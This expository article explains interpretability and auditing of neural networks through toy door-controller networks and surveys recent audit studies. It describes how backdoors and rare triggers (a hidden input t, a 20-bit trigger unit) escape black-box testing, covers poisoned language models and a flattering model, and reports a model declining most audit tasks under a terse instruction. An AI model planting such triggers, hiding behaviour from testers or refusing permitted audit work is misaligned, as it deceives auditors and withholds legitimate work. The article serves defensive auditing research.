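# Functional and semantic understanding of deep networks as a way to explain their decisions

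## Three ways to describe what a network does

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple steps, called layers, whose numerical settings are learned from data. Nobody wrote down the rules that a trained network follows, so anyone who asks why it gave a certain output has to work out a description afterwards. There are three kinds of description. The first covers input-output behaviour, which is the output the network gives for each input, regardless of how it gets there. The second covers the functional role of a part, which is what that part contributes to the output through its effects on other parts. The third covers the semantic content of an internal state, which is what that state represents in the world or the task.

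### Layers, weights and decisions

A layer takes a list of numbers and returns another list. Each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones plus a constant, usually followed by a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). In symbols, a layer computes

h = ReLU(Wx + c)

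where x is the incoming list, W the table of weights and c the list of constants, or biases. The output of one layer is the input of the next, and "deep" refers to the number of layers. Depth adds something because of the nonlinear function; without it, any stack of layers would collapse into one weighted sum. Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, gives the standard example. No single ReLU unit can compute "exactly one of these two inputs is 1", but a few layers of such units can.

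Weights stay fixed after training, while activations, the numbers a layer or unit produces for an input, depend on that input. A unit here means any part of the network we want to describe: a neuron (one entry of the list h), a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of entries), or a feature that a separate method has learned from the activations.

Training begins with random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs on example inputs are from the desired ones, and an algorithm repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Training also leaves no record of what each weight is for. In a network built with Bates's library, every weight has a known purpose, because the library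 compiles the description of a Turing machine, an idealised computer, directly into weights without training.

A network outputs numbers, and a stated rule turns them into a decision. An image classifier's decision is the label with the highest score. A door controller might open the door whenever its output reaches 1.

### Language models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a vector, called an embedding, and eventually computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Most current models use the transformer architecture, in which each position in the text has a vector that every layer reads and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel,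 because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through it.

Two sorts of layer alternate. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another, through several attention heads that work in parallel. MLP layers (for multilayer perceptron) transform the information at a single position, much as the layer formula above does. If r₀ is the embedding, and A and M are what each attention and MLP layer adds, then after L layers the residual stream is

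r_L = r₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (A_L + M_L)

apart from a rescaling step that the formula leaves out. Because the vector is a sum, a researcher can split it into one contribution per component, which is a large part of why transformers lend themselves to this kind of study. The contributions are not independent of each other, though: what a late layer adds depends on everything that earlier layers added before it.

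Individual entries of the residual stream need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every weight matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behaviour. For that reason, researchers often describe directions in language models rather than neurons.

The decision to explain may be one token, such as "yes", or a long answer or an action on a computer that the model produces over many tokens. Most current methods for tracing an output to internal parts explain a specific token, according to Barez and colleagues, and behaviour that spans a long text remains much harder to trace.

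### Three networks for one door

Suppose a building has an access controller with two binary inputs. The input a is 1 when the visitor's badge is valid, and b is 1 when the PIN is correct. The door opens when the output y is at least 1. Network 1 needs only one unit:

y = ReLU(a + b − 1)

For binary inputs this is logical AND, as Bates proves, and the pattern extends to any number of credentials: with k of them, the constant becomes −(k − 1). Network 2 has two hidden units, that is, units between input and output:

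h1 = a, h2 = ReLU(a − b), y = h1 − h2

| Badge a | PIN b | Network 1: a + b − 1 | Network 1: y | Network 2: h1 | Network 2: h2 | Network 2: y | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | shut |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | shut |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | shut |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | open |

The outputs agree in all four rows, so the two networks have the same input-output behaviour on binary inputs. They produce these outputs with different parts. When a visitor has a valid badge and a wrong PIN, the sum in Network 1 is 0. In Network 2, h1 and h2 both have activation 1, and one cancels the other.

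The functional role of h2 is to cancel h1's contribution to the output. If h2 were forced to zero, the door would open for any valid badge. Something similar may happen in real transformers, where Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear information from the residual stream by adding its negative.

The semantic content of h2 is what the unit stands for. It has activation 1 only when a valid badge is used with a wrong PIN, so a natural reading is that it stands for that mismatch (a stolen badge, perhaps). *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several fields use the word "representation", starts from roughly this idea of an internal state that has content or stands in for something, such as a part of the environment. Philosophers separate the vehicle, the internal item that carries the content, from the content itself. In Network 2, the vehicle is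 h2 and the content is the mismatch. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers on neural networks often blur the two by using "feature" for both.

A unit's role can change without its content changing, and vice versa. If h2 were connected to an alarm instead of the door, it would still stand for a valid badge with a wrong PIN, but it would do a different job. A unit that detects closing time could subtract from y just as h2 does, so it would have the same role but different content. How independent role and content are is open to dispute. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) draws on a tradition in which an internal state has its content because of its causal role, which includes both what causes the state and what the state causes. If that is right, h2 might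 no longer stand for anything in particular if it were connected to the lobby lights.

Asking about the parts is useful even when the outputs agree. Suppose the badge reader develops a fault and sends a 2. With no PIN, Network 1 gives ReLU(2 + 0 − 1) = 1 and the door opens, while Network 2 gives 2 − 2 = 0 and it stays shut. The formulas make this difference easy to predict, but the four rows of outputs give no sign of it. A tester who happened to send a 2 would also have found the difference, without looking at the formulas. This fits the argument by Williams and colleagues that edge cases and patterns of breakdown are evidence about mechanism, and that studying behaviour should not be set against studying internals.

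Trained networks differ in the same way. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but they differed in how many hidden units they needed to carry the answer. The paper also compared training runs of one language model that differed only in their random starting point. In one run, a single attention head was enough to carry the answer to a task, while in another the smallest sufficient set found had five heads. The two models' accuracies were 99% and 97%, so their behaviour was close but not identical.

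Looking inside a network does not always yield a single explanation either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a network trained to detect whether exactly one of its inputs is 1. The network was small enough for the researchers to list every candidate circuit in it. Several incompatible explanations passed their tests, and they knew of no agreed criterion for choosing among them.

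Network 3 is Network 1 with an extra input t, which is 0 in all the test data:

y = ReLU(a + b − 1) + ReLU(t)

It passes every test that Network 1 passes. But when t = 1, y is at least 1 whatever a and b are, so the door opens for anyone. If someone put that term there on purpose, it is a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Auditors look for backdoors in real models too. Recording the activations during the tests would not reveal this one, because the unit ReLU(t) stays at 0 throughout.

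A tester can find the extra term by trying t = 1 or by reading the formula. Black-box access only lets the tester query the model, so they have to happen to try the right input. If they have white-box access, which includes the weights and activations, they can see the extra term directly. Both methods are easy with three binary inputs and a one-line formula. But a language model has too many possible prompts to try them all, and its billions of weights can't be read the way a formula can.

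Even the formula gives only the functional role of the extra unit, which is to raise y regardless of badge and PIN, and not the semantic content of t. The input might come from the fire alarm, in which case the door ought to open, or it might be a signal known only to the installer. Whether Network 3 has a security hole depends on which it is, and an auditor has to find that out from how t connects to the building.

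### Who wants an explanation

Different people want to know different things about the same controller. According to *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), developers want explanations mainly for quality assurance: testing, debugging and making a system more robust. The door's developer needs to know about parts, because the fault with the badge reader lies in how Network 1 adds up its inputs.

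People affected by a decision often want to know whether they can contest it. A visitor with a valid badge and a wrong PIN may need to know only that the correct PIN would have opened the door. That statement describes only input-output behaviour, and it is true of all three networks while t = 0. *Information That Matters* (2024) reports that explanations in practice rarely meet the needs of people affected by algorithmic decisions.

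Regulators and auditors may require rigorous documentation that a system complies with legal and ethical standards. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that such formality can conflict with the simplicity that end users look for. A security auditor asks a narrower question: whether a hidden mechanism lies behind harmless behaviour. In the door example, a satisfactory answer has to mention ReLU(t) and explain what t stands for.

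Input attribution, a widely used way to explain single decisions, scores each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it influenced the output. Saliency maps measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, while LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on slightly altered inputs. Neither method shows what the network computes between input and output.

### From image networks to language models

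Attempts to see what happens inside a network are older than deep learning. Barez and colleagues trace them to Hinton's 1986 work on concepts that networks learn to spread over many units. The modern work began with images in 2014, when Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of the image classifier AlexNet and found that early layers detected edges while deeper ones responded to more complex patterns. Others soon found single neurons in text networks that tracked quotation marks or brackets. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes, small models that predict a property from activations, to catalogue what activations contain. In 2020 a group around the online journal Distill began to describe image networks as circuits of interpretable features, and the following year Elhage and colleagues applied this approach, mechanistic interpretability, to small transformers. By mid-2024 sparse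 autoencoders, second networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features, worked on models with billions of parameters. Some of the largest teams have since turned from seeking complete accounts of a network to more immediate uses. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and seven colleagues, 2025) announced such a change at Google DeepMind, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described one at the AI company Anthropic, towards monitoring models and investigating misbehaviour. Anthropic already had a tool for that purpose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training language models to turn activations into readable text and using them to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) still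 defends the older ambition. It argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that the field misread the early evidence that they could not.

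## What input-output behaviour shows and what it leaves open

Two networks compute the same function over a set of inputs X if they give the same output for every input in it:

f(x) = g(x) for every x in X

Two networks agree on a test set T if f(x) = g(x) for every input x in T. Since T is finite and usually a tiny part of X, networks that agree on T may still compute different functions. Whether two networks compute the same function also depends on which inputs X includes. The first two door controllers compute the same function over binary inputs, but not once X includes the faulty badge reading of 2. Exact equality is often too strict for outputs with many decimals, so a researcher may require only that f(x) and g(x) never differ by more than a small ε, or that they lead to the same decision.

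Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that a network's weights and architecture together determine its behaviour on every possible input. But different weights can produce the same behaviour. Reordering the hidden units of a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes no output. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings, so comparing two networks' weights number by number is a poor test of whether they behave the same way.

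For small networks, researchers can sometimes prove instead that two networks behave the same. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) includes such a task in a benchmark for language models. The model receives two ReLU networks, each with 16 inputs between −1 and 1, and must decide whether they agree for all such inputs. It must support a yes with a certificate that a grader can check, such as an upper bound on the largest difference, and a no with an input on which the networks differ. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed all 15 instances of verification tasks whose answers can be determined from the weights alone. No comparable proof exists for two large language models, and their developers rely on tests.

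### The argument that tests are not enough

The argument has three premises: tests cover finitely many inputs, networks that agree on those inputs can differ on others, and those differences may cause harm. If all three are true, passing every test does not establish that a network is safe. The argument leaves open whether examining the network's internals would establish this.

Any set of tests is finite, but it can cover every possible input if there are few enough. Network 3 has three binary inputs and therefore only eight cases to test, and even 20 binary inputs give only about a million. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens, which is too many to test. The number of inputs matters less when a network's output changes smoothly, because we can then infer a good deal about the outputs between a few test points.

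The second premise is mathematically certain, since anyone who knows the test set can add a unit like the extra one in Network 3. A network can also differ from its description without anyone intending it. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had language models write the weights of networks that play the arcade game Breakout, and then had other models translate those networks into Python. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 translated one network into a program that chose the same move as the network in every game state the researchers tested. The program's rules were exact only for boards that can occur in a game, so it and the network could choose different moves on impossible boards, but this difference is harmless because those boards never come up in play.

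Most of the dispute therefore concerns the third premise. Suppose the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs in use. If a network fails on a fraction p of them, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent tests is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN), which falls to 5% when pN = 3. So a million tests without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below three in a million, whatever happens inside the network. The bound no longer applies once the inputs change or somebody starts choosing them.

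### A trigger of 20 bits

To see how bad this can get, add one unit to a network with binary inputs:

u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀ − 19)

This is the AND unit of the door controller with 20 credentials. It has activation 1 when all 20 chosen bits are set and 0 otherwise. A uniform random input sets them all with probability (1/2)²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 cases. The probability that N random tests all miss it is

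(1 − 1/1,048,576)^N ≈ e^(−N/1,048,576)

For a million tests this comes to about 39%. A 95% chance of setting off the unit requires about 3.1 million tests, and each extra bit in the trigger doubles that number. With 40 bits, a million tests have less than a one-in-a-million chance of setting it off.

If the network then processes a billion random inputs, the 20-bit unit will fire about 950 times, but an attacker who knows the 20 bits can make it fire with a single input.

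A tester with black-box access can sometimes do much better than random sampling. If the network had only these 20 inputs, the tester could try each of the 1,048,576 possible inputs once. If the output rose a little with each correct bit, the tester could find the trigger by changing one bit at a time. But u stays at 0 until all 20 bits are set, so the output doesn't show how close an input is to the trigger. As in Network 3, the trigger is visible in the weights: 20 of them are 1, and the constant is −19. A trigger in a large trained network might not sit in a single unit like this, and there are proofs that some backdoors escape any practical amount of testing.

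### An audit that did not need the weights

The argument so far favours looking inside the network. The most direct evidence against this comes from *Computation, not weight access*, in which Liu and Yang (2026) asked whether a language model audits a network better when it can see the weights.

They trained small networks to predict death within one month of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. They simulated the patients, 20,000 per cohort, and so knew which relationships the data contained. Besides ten clinical inputs such as age and hypertension, the main set of networks received ten laboratory values, l₁ to l₁₀, each between 0 and 10 and with no medical meaning. Into some cohorts the researchers planted a relationship that medical knowledge could not help anyone guess. One was a threshold, which added

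0.9 × max(l₃ − 6, 0)

to the log-odds of death, so that the third laboratory value mattered only above 6. The other was an interaction,

1.6 × σ(l₅) × σ(l₈), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2(x − 5)))

Here σ rises from near 0 to near 1 around x = 5, so the risk increased only when both values were high. Other cohorts had this effect planted at half strength or had nothing planted. Before using a network, Liu and Yang checked that it had learned at least half of the planted strength.

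GPT-6 Astra had to explain each network and write a simple formula, called a surrogate, that reproduced the network's predictions. A planted relationship counted as recovered if its effect in the surrogate had the right sign and was at least half as large as its effect in the network. There were three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained the weights and Astra had no tools. In the other two, Astra had a calculator that ran numerical code, either with the weights loaded (white-box access) or with only a function that returned the network's predictions (black-box access).

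| Network | Planted relationship | Weights in prompt, no tools | Calculator, white box | Calculator, black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,457 weights | Threshold | 3 of 3 (0.52–1.43) | 3 of 3 (1.02–1.03) | 3 of 3 (1.03–1.07) |
| 3,457 weights | Interaction | 1 of 3 (0.00–2.39) | 3 of 3 (0.97–1.03) | 3 of 3 (1.02–1.10) |
| 38,401 weights | Threshold | not run | 3 of 3 (1.00–1.02) | 3 of 3 (1.02–1.04) |
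| 38,401 weights | Interaction | not run | 3 of 3 (0.98–1.08) | 3 of 3 (0.97) |

The brackets give the strength of the relationship in the surrogate divided by its strength in the network, so 1 is a perfect match.

Without tools, Astra succeeded only on the small networks. It recovered the relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights, in five of six runs at 1,217 weights, and in four of six at 3,457. In the failed runs, it reported that it could not carry out the calculations it had planned. It had correctly calculated the network's slope at one mid-range patient, but then applied that slope to every other patient even though the network is not linear.

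With the calculator, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks of 353 to 38,401 weights. It had access to the weights in 27 of those runs but not in the other 12. It raised no false alarms in 21 control runs on networks with nothing planted. Because these samples are small, the true rates could be somewhat worse. The 95% intervals extend down to 91% for recovery and up to 15% for false alarms.

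A second experiment came closer to a real audit. Liu and Yang trained a network of 209 weights on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of patients. This might happen if families took dying relatives home. The network gave these women about a fifth of the odds of death given by a network trained on correct records. With the calculator, Astra identified the group almost exactly in all six runs, including three without the weights. In six runs on the network trained on correct records, it raised one false alarm, in a run with the weights. A short search program with no language model found the group in under a second, but it put the age limit at 70, and its designers already knew what kind of group to look for.

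The wording of the instructions mattered more than access to the weights. Under a one-sentence default instruction, Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks without the calculator, often on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. With a longer instruction to make a reasonable choice and carry on, it declined none of 24.

### Why rearranging the units changed nothing

Liu and Yang also checked whether Astra was recognising patterns of numbers or working out the function. A hidden unit in these networks contributes v × tanh(w·x + b) to the next layer, where w is its incoming weights, b its constant and v its outgoing weight. The next layer adds up these contributions, so their order doesn't matter. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of w, b and v together leaves the contribution unchanged. They reordered the hidden units of two 105-weight networks and reversed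 the signs for half of the units, which changed every weight in the table without changing the function. Without tools, Astra read the same relationships as before, with strengths of 2.44 (previously 2.35) and 1.71 (previously 1.72).

Reordering alone would have been a weak check. Kundu (2026) used it in a similar study, *Same Fix, Different Weights*, and concluded that it was close to trivial, because the language model reads input by input and reordering doesn't change the set of weights attached to each input. Reversing signs does change that set, though not the size of any weight. Astra's surrogates still tracked the networks' predictions closely, which is better evidence because they could hardly have done so from the sizes of the weights alone.

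If an answer stays true however the network's units are rearranged, it is about input-output behaviour. Liu and Yang asked for and scored this kind of answer, a formula that gives the same predictions as the network. Enough well-chosen queries can supply all the evidence relevant to finding such a formula. Liu and Yang did not ask which units carry the threshold, and Astra could not have learned this from queries alone.

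They also planted nothing rare. The threshold affects the 40% of patients whose l₃ is above 6, and even the farmers make up 4%. A random sample of 100 patients misses a group of that size less than 2% of the time. The 20-bit trigger is about 42,000 times rarer than that group. The networks were also small and smooth, with at most 20 inputs, and nobody had tried to hide anything from an auditor. Large language models differ in all these respects, and some can detect when they are being tested.

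Liu and Yang discuss a result that seems to contradict theirs. Nusrat and Nusrat gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks for planning radiotherapy, and it named the planted flaw in 16 of 18. It did worse in a black-box condition with few queries and no calculator. Liu and Yang infer that the budget for queries and computation determines performance. That explains both studies well enough, and it also explains why neither extends to triggers, since no budget is large enough to find a 100-bit trigger.

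### What an agent misses when it queries a function

An auditor can also miss faults that are not especially rare. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built more than 2,000 test functions with known definitions and let language models query them as black boxes. Some functions did arithmetic, some altered strings of letters, and some imitated neurons that respond to a concept such as road transport. Several had a local exception. For example, one returned the capital of any country except those in Asia, and some numeric functions returned noise over part of their range.

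The best agent tested was built on GPT-4. It chose its own inputs, formed a hypothesis and revised it as results came in. It failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It typically found the general rule but missed the exception.

Much of this failure came from poor search. The agents tended to begin with words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which give no information about a function that responds to arachnids. When the researchers supplied some starting examples, GPT-4's success on the concept functions rose from 56% to 89%. In the numeric functions, querying every whole number from −128 to 128 would have hit a noisy interval several times, since these intervals were 5 to 20 units long.

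The 48% is weak evidence about current agents, because GPT-4 is an old model and averaged about four exchanges with each function. In Liu and Yang's study, Astra made 7 to 15 calls to its calculator, and each call could run the network on many inputs. The kind of mistake still deserves attention in an audit, because a description that is right for most inputs can read exactly like one that is right for all of them.

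### Reading weights without running the network

Liu and Yang were responding to a claim about white-box access made days earlier. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported that Astra could identify a small network's purpose from its weights. In one demonstration, Astra was given 17,253 numbers and no tools, and answered with 99% confidence that the network played Breakout. It named the right game for all four networks tested, and the right shape for three networks that draw circles, squares or triangles. Takehi and colleagues described this ability as well beyond what they would expect from humans or conventional algorithms.

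Several critics replied within days. Honnibal (2026), in *'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objected that the post conflated reading raw weights directly with analysing them using code. Only three of its experiments gave Astra raw weights and no tools, all on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a real language model, Astra could write Python. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, drew the same distinction and got a much smaller open model to name one of the games.

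*LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) explains why the games were easy to name. Each network received the board as a grid, with separate labelled channels for the player, moving objects and so on, so each weight in the first layer corresponds to a known square and kind of object. Three lines of Python turn these weights into a heatmap, in which Breakout's paddle appears as a row along the bottom.

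Goworek and colleagues tested this and reproduced the original result. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in 12 of 12 attempts but fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, which shows that the models were using the weights. The researchers then trained networks on three new games. Astra worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed the rules. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes and named the game but got wrong a rule that an auditor would need to know. It concluded that the player caught moles by stepping on them, when the player had to stand still to whack them.

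Kundu found a related weakness in Claude Opus 5.5. When asked what data a network was trained on, it often gave the answer it expected instead of working it out from the network. It was shown the middle layers of three small language models, trained on Python, romanised Japanese and English respectively, and answered "English" in all 15 runs. It did correctly recognise all ten untrained networks as untrained, so it was not simply making up its answers.

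Language models can read a network's weights much more exactly when the network began as a program. Goworek and colleagues gave two models the weights of a Breakout network that Astra had written, in which only 815 of 20,486 weights were nonzero. Without running the network, both models turned it into Python that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. Both also found that the network's moves do not depend on the bricks. In a network trained in the usual way, nearly all the weights are nonzero, and nobody has shown that a language model can recover such a network's full rules as exactly from its weights alone.

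### How much access an audit needs

Before these experiments, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) had argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only query a model lack their strongest tools. With white-box access, auditors can use the weights to search for inputs that cause failures, which is far more efficient than guessing. They can also study the model's internals and train it further to see whether hidden abilities emerge. Barez and colleagues add that behavioural safety measures, such as having people attack a model with hostile prompts, are not robust against deceptive models.

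*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Querying a system produces concrete evidence about it, works with any architecture, and carries fewer risks than handing over the weights. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more than black-box access.

Later evidence suggests that queries are often enough to detect faults that affect many inputs. Liu and Yang's biased network is one case. Another is Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that tends to repeat itself until it runs out of space. Kundu let Claude Opus 5.5 run the model on practice problems and edit its weights, and in each of three attempts Claude spotted the repetition in the first batch of answers. It needed the weights only for the repair, which raised the model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%. About a third of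 the gain came from a change equivalent to using a different sampling setting, which requires no access to the weights. In Takehi and colleagues' experiment, Astra had repaired the same fault by editing two middle layers, whereas Claude made its edits near the output. A repair that improves behaviour therefore need not locate the fault's only cause.

Rare triggers are an obvious reason to want white-box access, but the evidence that it helps find them is weaker than Casper and colleagues' argument might suggest. Goworek and colleagues trained language models of 190 million parameters to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. They gave Astra one such model and a clean one as text files, and did not let it run the models or write code. Astra picked out the poisoned model in 10 of 10 attempts when the poison had been present throughout training. When the poison came at the end,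 it succeeded in 7 of 10, and guessing would do at least as well about 17% of the time. Astra never found the keyword or described what the model did. Its best clue was that a few very rare tokens showed signs of training in the poisoned model, but these signs probably came from the gibberish rather than the keyword.

Random prompts would probably have missed the backdoor, so a warning that something is wrong has some value. The test also excluded most of what Casper and colleagues ask for, because Astra could not compute with the weights or run the model. Another option is to train a language model specifically for the task, as in a project called Weight Oracles.

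*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) points out a failure in Takehi and colleagues' own results. Astra was wrong or undecided in all four attempts to tell from the weights which of two language models had learned to flatter its users. Once it could see the models' attention patterns on texts it chose, it was right for three pairs out of three, though guessing would do as well one time in eight. Claude Opus 5.5 later identified the flatterer in all three of Kundu's own pairs without running the models, but Kundu had also given it their vocabulary, which may have made the task easier.

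Weights also give an incomplete picture of a network's behaviour, because they do not include the data it processes. In Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's benchmark, Astra could write code and run a network up to 50 times. It passed all 448 instances in which the weights alone determined the answer, but only 514 of the 742 in which the answer depended on how a network treats real data Astra had not seen, such as new photographs. On verification tasks of the second kind, it passed 32 of 57. One recurring mistake was to assume that two networks with similar weights behave the same way.

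## What a part does: functional role and causal tests

To find out which units carry a relationship such as Liu and Yang's planted threshold, a researcher has to change something inside the network and observe the output. An intervention sets a unit u to a chosen value v while the network processes an input x, after which the later layers compute as usual. Let

f(x; u ← v)

stand for the resulting output. The functional role of u is how this output depends on v across inputs, together with the route by which the effect reaches the output. In Network 2, the door controller with h1 = a, h2 = ReLU(a − b) and y = h1 − h2, setting h2 to v gives y = a − v. Raising h2 by 1 therefore always lowers y by 1.

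Information can be present in a network without playing a functional role. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not use the word. To identify causes, they adopt a test from the philosophy of causation: X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while every other variable stays fixed.

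### Why a list of parts is not enough

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that explainable AI research tends to use a divide-and-conquer strategy, and so fails to show how a trained system works as a whole. In their view, safety requires understanding the system's functional organisation, which researchers should seek with the coordinated strategies of the life sciences. Williams and colleagues describe one such strategy, a cycle of running several kinds of experiment, combining the data, testing hypotheses and refining theories.

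*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) sets out steps for explaining a phenomenon by its mechanism, meaning the parts whose organised activities produce it. Decomposition breaks the phenomenon into smaller jobs, and localisation matches each job to a part, with evidence that the part does it. An optional step, recomposition, builds a working model from the description. For Network 2, decomposition might split "admit if badge and PIN" into "detect a valid badge" and "count against admission if the PIN is wrong". Localisation would then assign these jobs to h1 and h2.

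A strict mechanist could object that a neural network has no parts in the required sense, since it usually exists as matrix operations on general-purpose hardware. Rabiza replies that an explanation without the physical details can still be useful as a "mechanism sketch". The philosopher Kathleen Creel doubted in 2020 that a map of subcomponents helps much when they are as tiny and numerous as neurons. To address this, Rabiza suggests looking for larger units, such as groups of connected neurons.

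Creel uses the word "functional" differently. Her functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the whole system follows. Someone can know that the door follows the rule "badge and PIN" without knowing that h2 exists. Rabiza calls this kind of knowledge algorithmic transparency and concedes that decomposition does not fully provide it. In psychology, Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld (2019) contrast functional understanding, which rests on what a thing is for, with mechanistic understanding, which rests on its parts and causes. Functional role as defined here is mechanistic in their sense, because h2 cancels h1 whether or not anyone intended it to.

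### Rebuilding a curve detector by hand

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), by researchers at OpenAI, carries out all of Rabiza's steps on InceptionV1, an image classifier. As Rabiza recounts, the researchers started from neurons in the fifth convolutional layer that respond to curves. (A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in an image.) For each neuron, they made a grid of pictures showing what the neurons feeding into it respond to and how strongly each one influences it. They worked back to the input in this way and sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families. In the resulting diagram, filters for edges at particular angles feed into rough line detectors, which feed into detectors for lines and early curves, which feed into the curve detectors.

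The researchers then took a blank network and set its weights by hand to follow the diagram. They showed both networks the same synthetic images, and the handmade curve detectors responded much as the trained ones did. This is stronger evidence than convincing pictures, because if the description had omitted something important for those images, the handmade detectors would probably have behaved differently. The test does not rule out that the trained neurons also do other things. Explaining how the network detects curves also does not fully explain why it labels a photograph "teapot".

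### Ablation and patching

Few parts of a language model are easy to understand from the weights, so researchers rely more on interventions. In an ablation, they remove a unit's contribution and see what changes. They can replace its activation with zero, with its average over many inputs (mean ablation), or with its value on some other input (resampling). The choice of replacement can change the conclusion, even for a unit as simple as h2. Its average over the four possible inputs is 1/4, and the door opens only when y is at least 1.

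| What replaces h2 | Valid badge, correct PIN | Valid badge, wrong PIN |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (normal run) | opens | stays shut |
| Zero | opens | opens |
| Average, 1/4 | stays shut (y = 0.75) | stays shut (y = 0.75) |
| Value from a random input | opens 3 times in 4 | opens 3 times in 4 |

Zero ablation correctly suggests that h2 keeps people out. Mean ablation sets h2 to a value that never occurs in normal use, which leads to the wrong conclusion that the door cannot open without h2.

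Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a similar conflict in a language model. Qwen3-0.6B answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the correct answer's lead over the other option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also carried over to reworded and new questions, so by the usual standards the selected neurons looked important for answering. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions made almost no difference, because their activations were nearly the same whichever country the question was about. The model needed these neurons' activity, but there was no evidence that it carried information about specific capitals.

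Activation patching makes the replacement more informative by choosing the other input carefully. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs. The clean run uses the original input, and the corrupt run uses an altered input that lacks whatever should produce the behaviour. In the patched run, the researcher copies one component's activation from one of these runs into the other. Noising puts a corrupt activation into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary. To test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupt run.

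In the clean run for Network 2, a visitor has both credentials (h1 = 1, h2 = 0, door open). In the corrupt run, the visitor has a wrong PIN (h1 = 1, h2 = 1, door shut). Copying the corrupt h2 into the clean run shuts the door, and copying the clean h2 into the corrupt run opens it. Patching h1 has no effect because h1 is 1 in both runs. If the corrupt visitor instead had an invalid badge and a correct PIN, only patching h1 would change whether the door opens. Patching therefore finds only the parts that respond to the difference between the two chosen inputs.

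### Circuits and attribution graphs

Barez and colleagues point out that describing features one at a time leaves out how they combine. One remedy from the 1990s was to sort a recurrent network's hidden activations into a few states and describe the network as a machine that moves between them. Most researchers now look for a circuit, a small part of the network's wiring that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. In a transformer, the wiring diagram usually has a node for each attention head and MLP layer. An edge runs from one node to a later one if the later one can read what the earlier one added to the residual stream.

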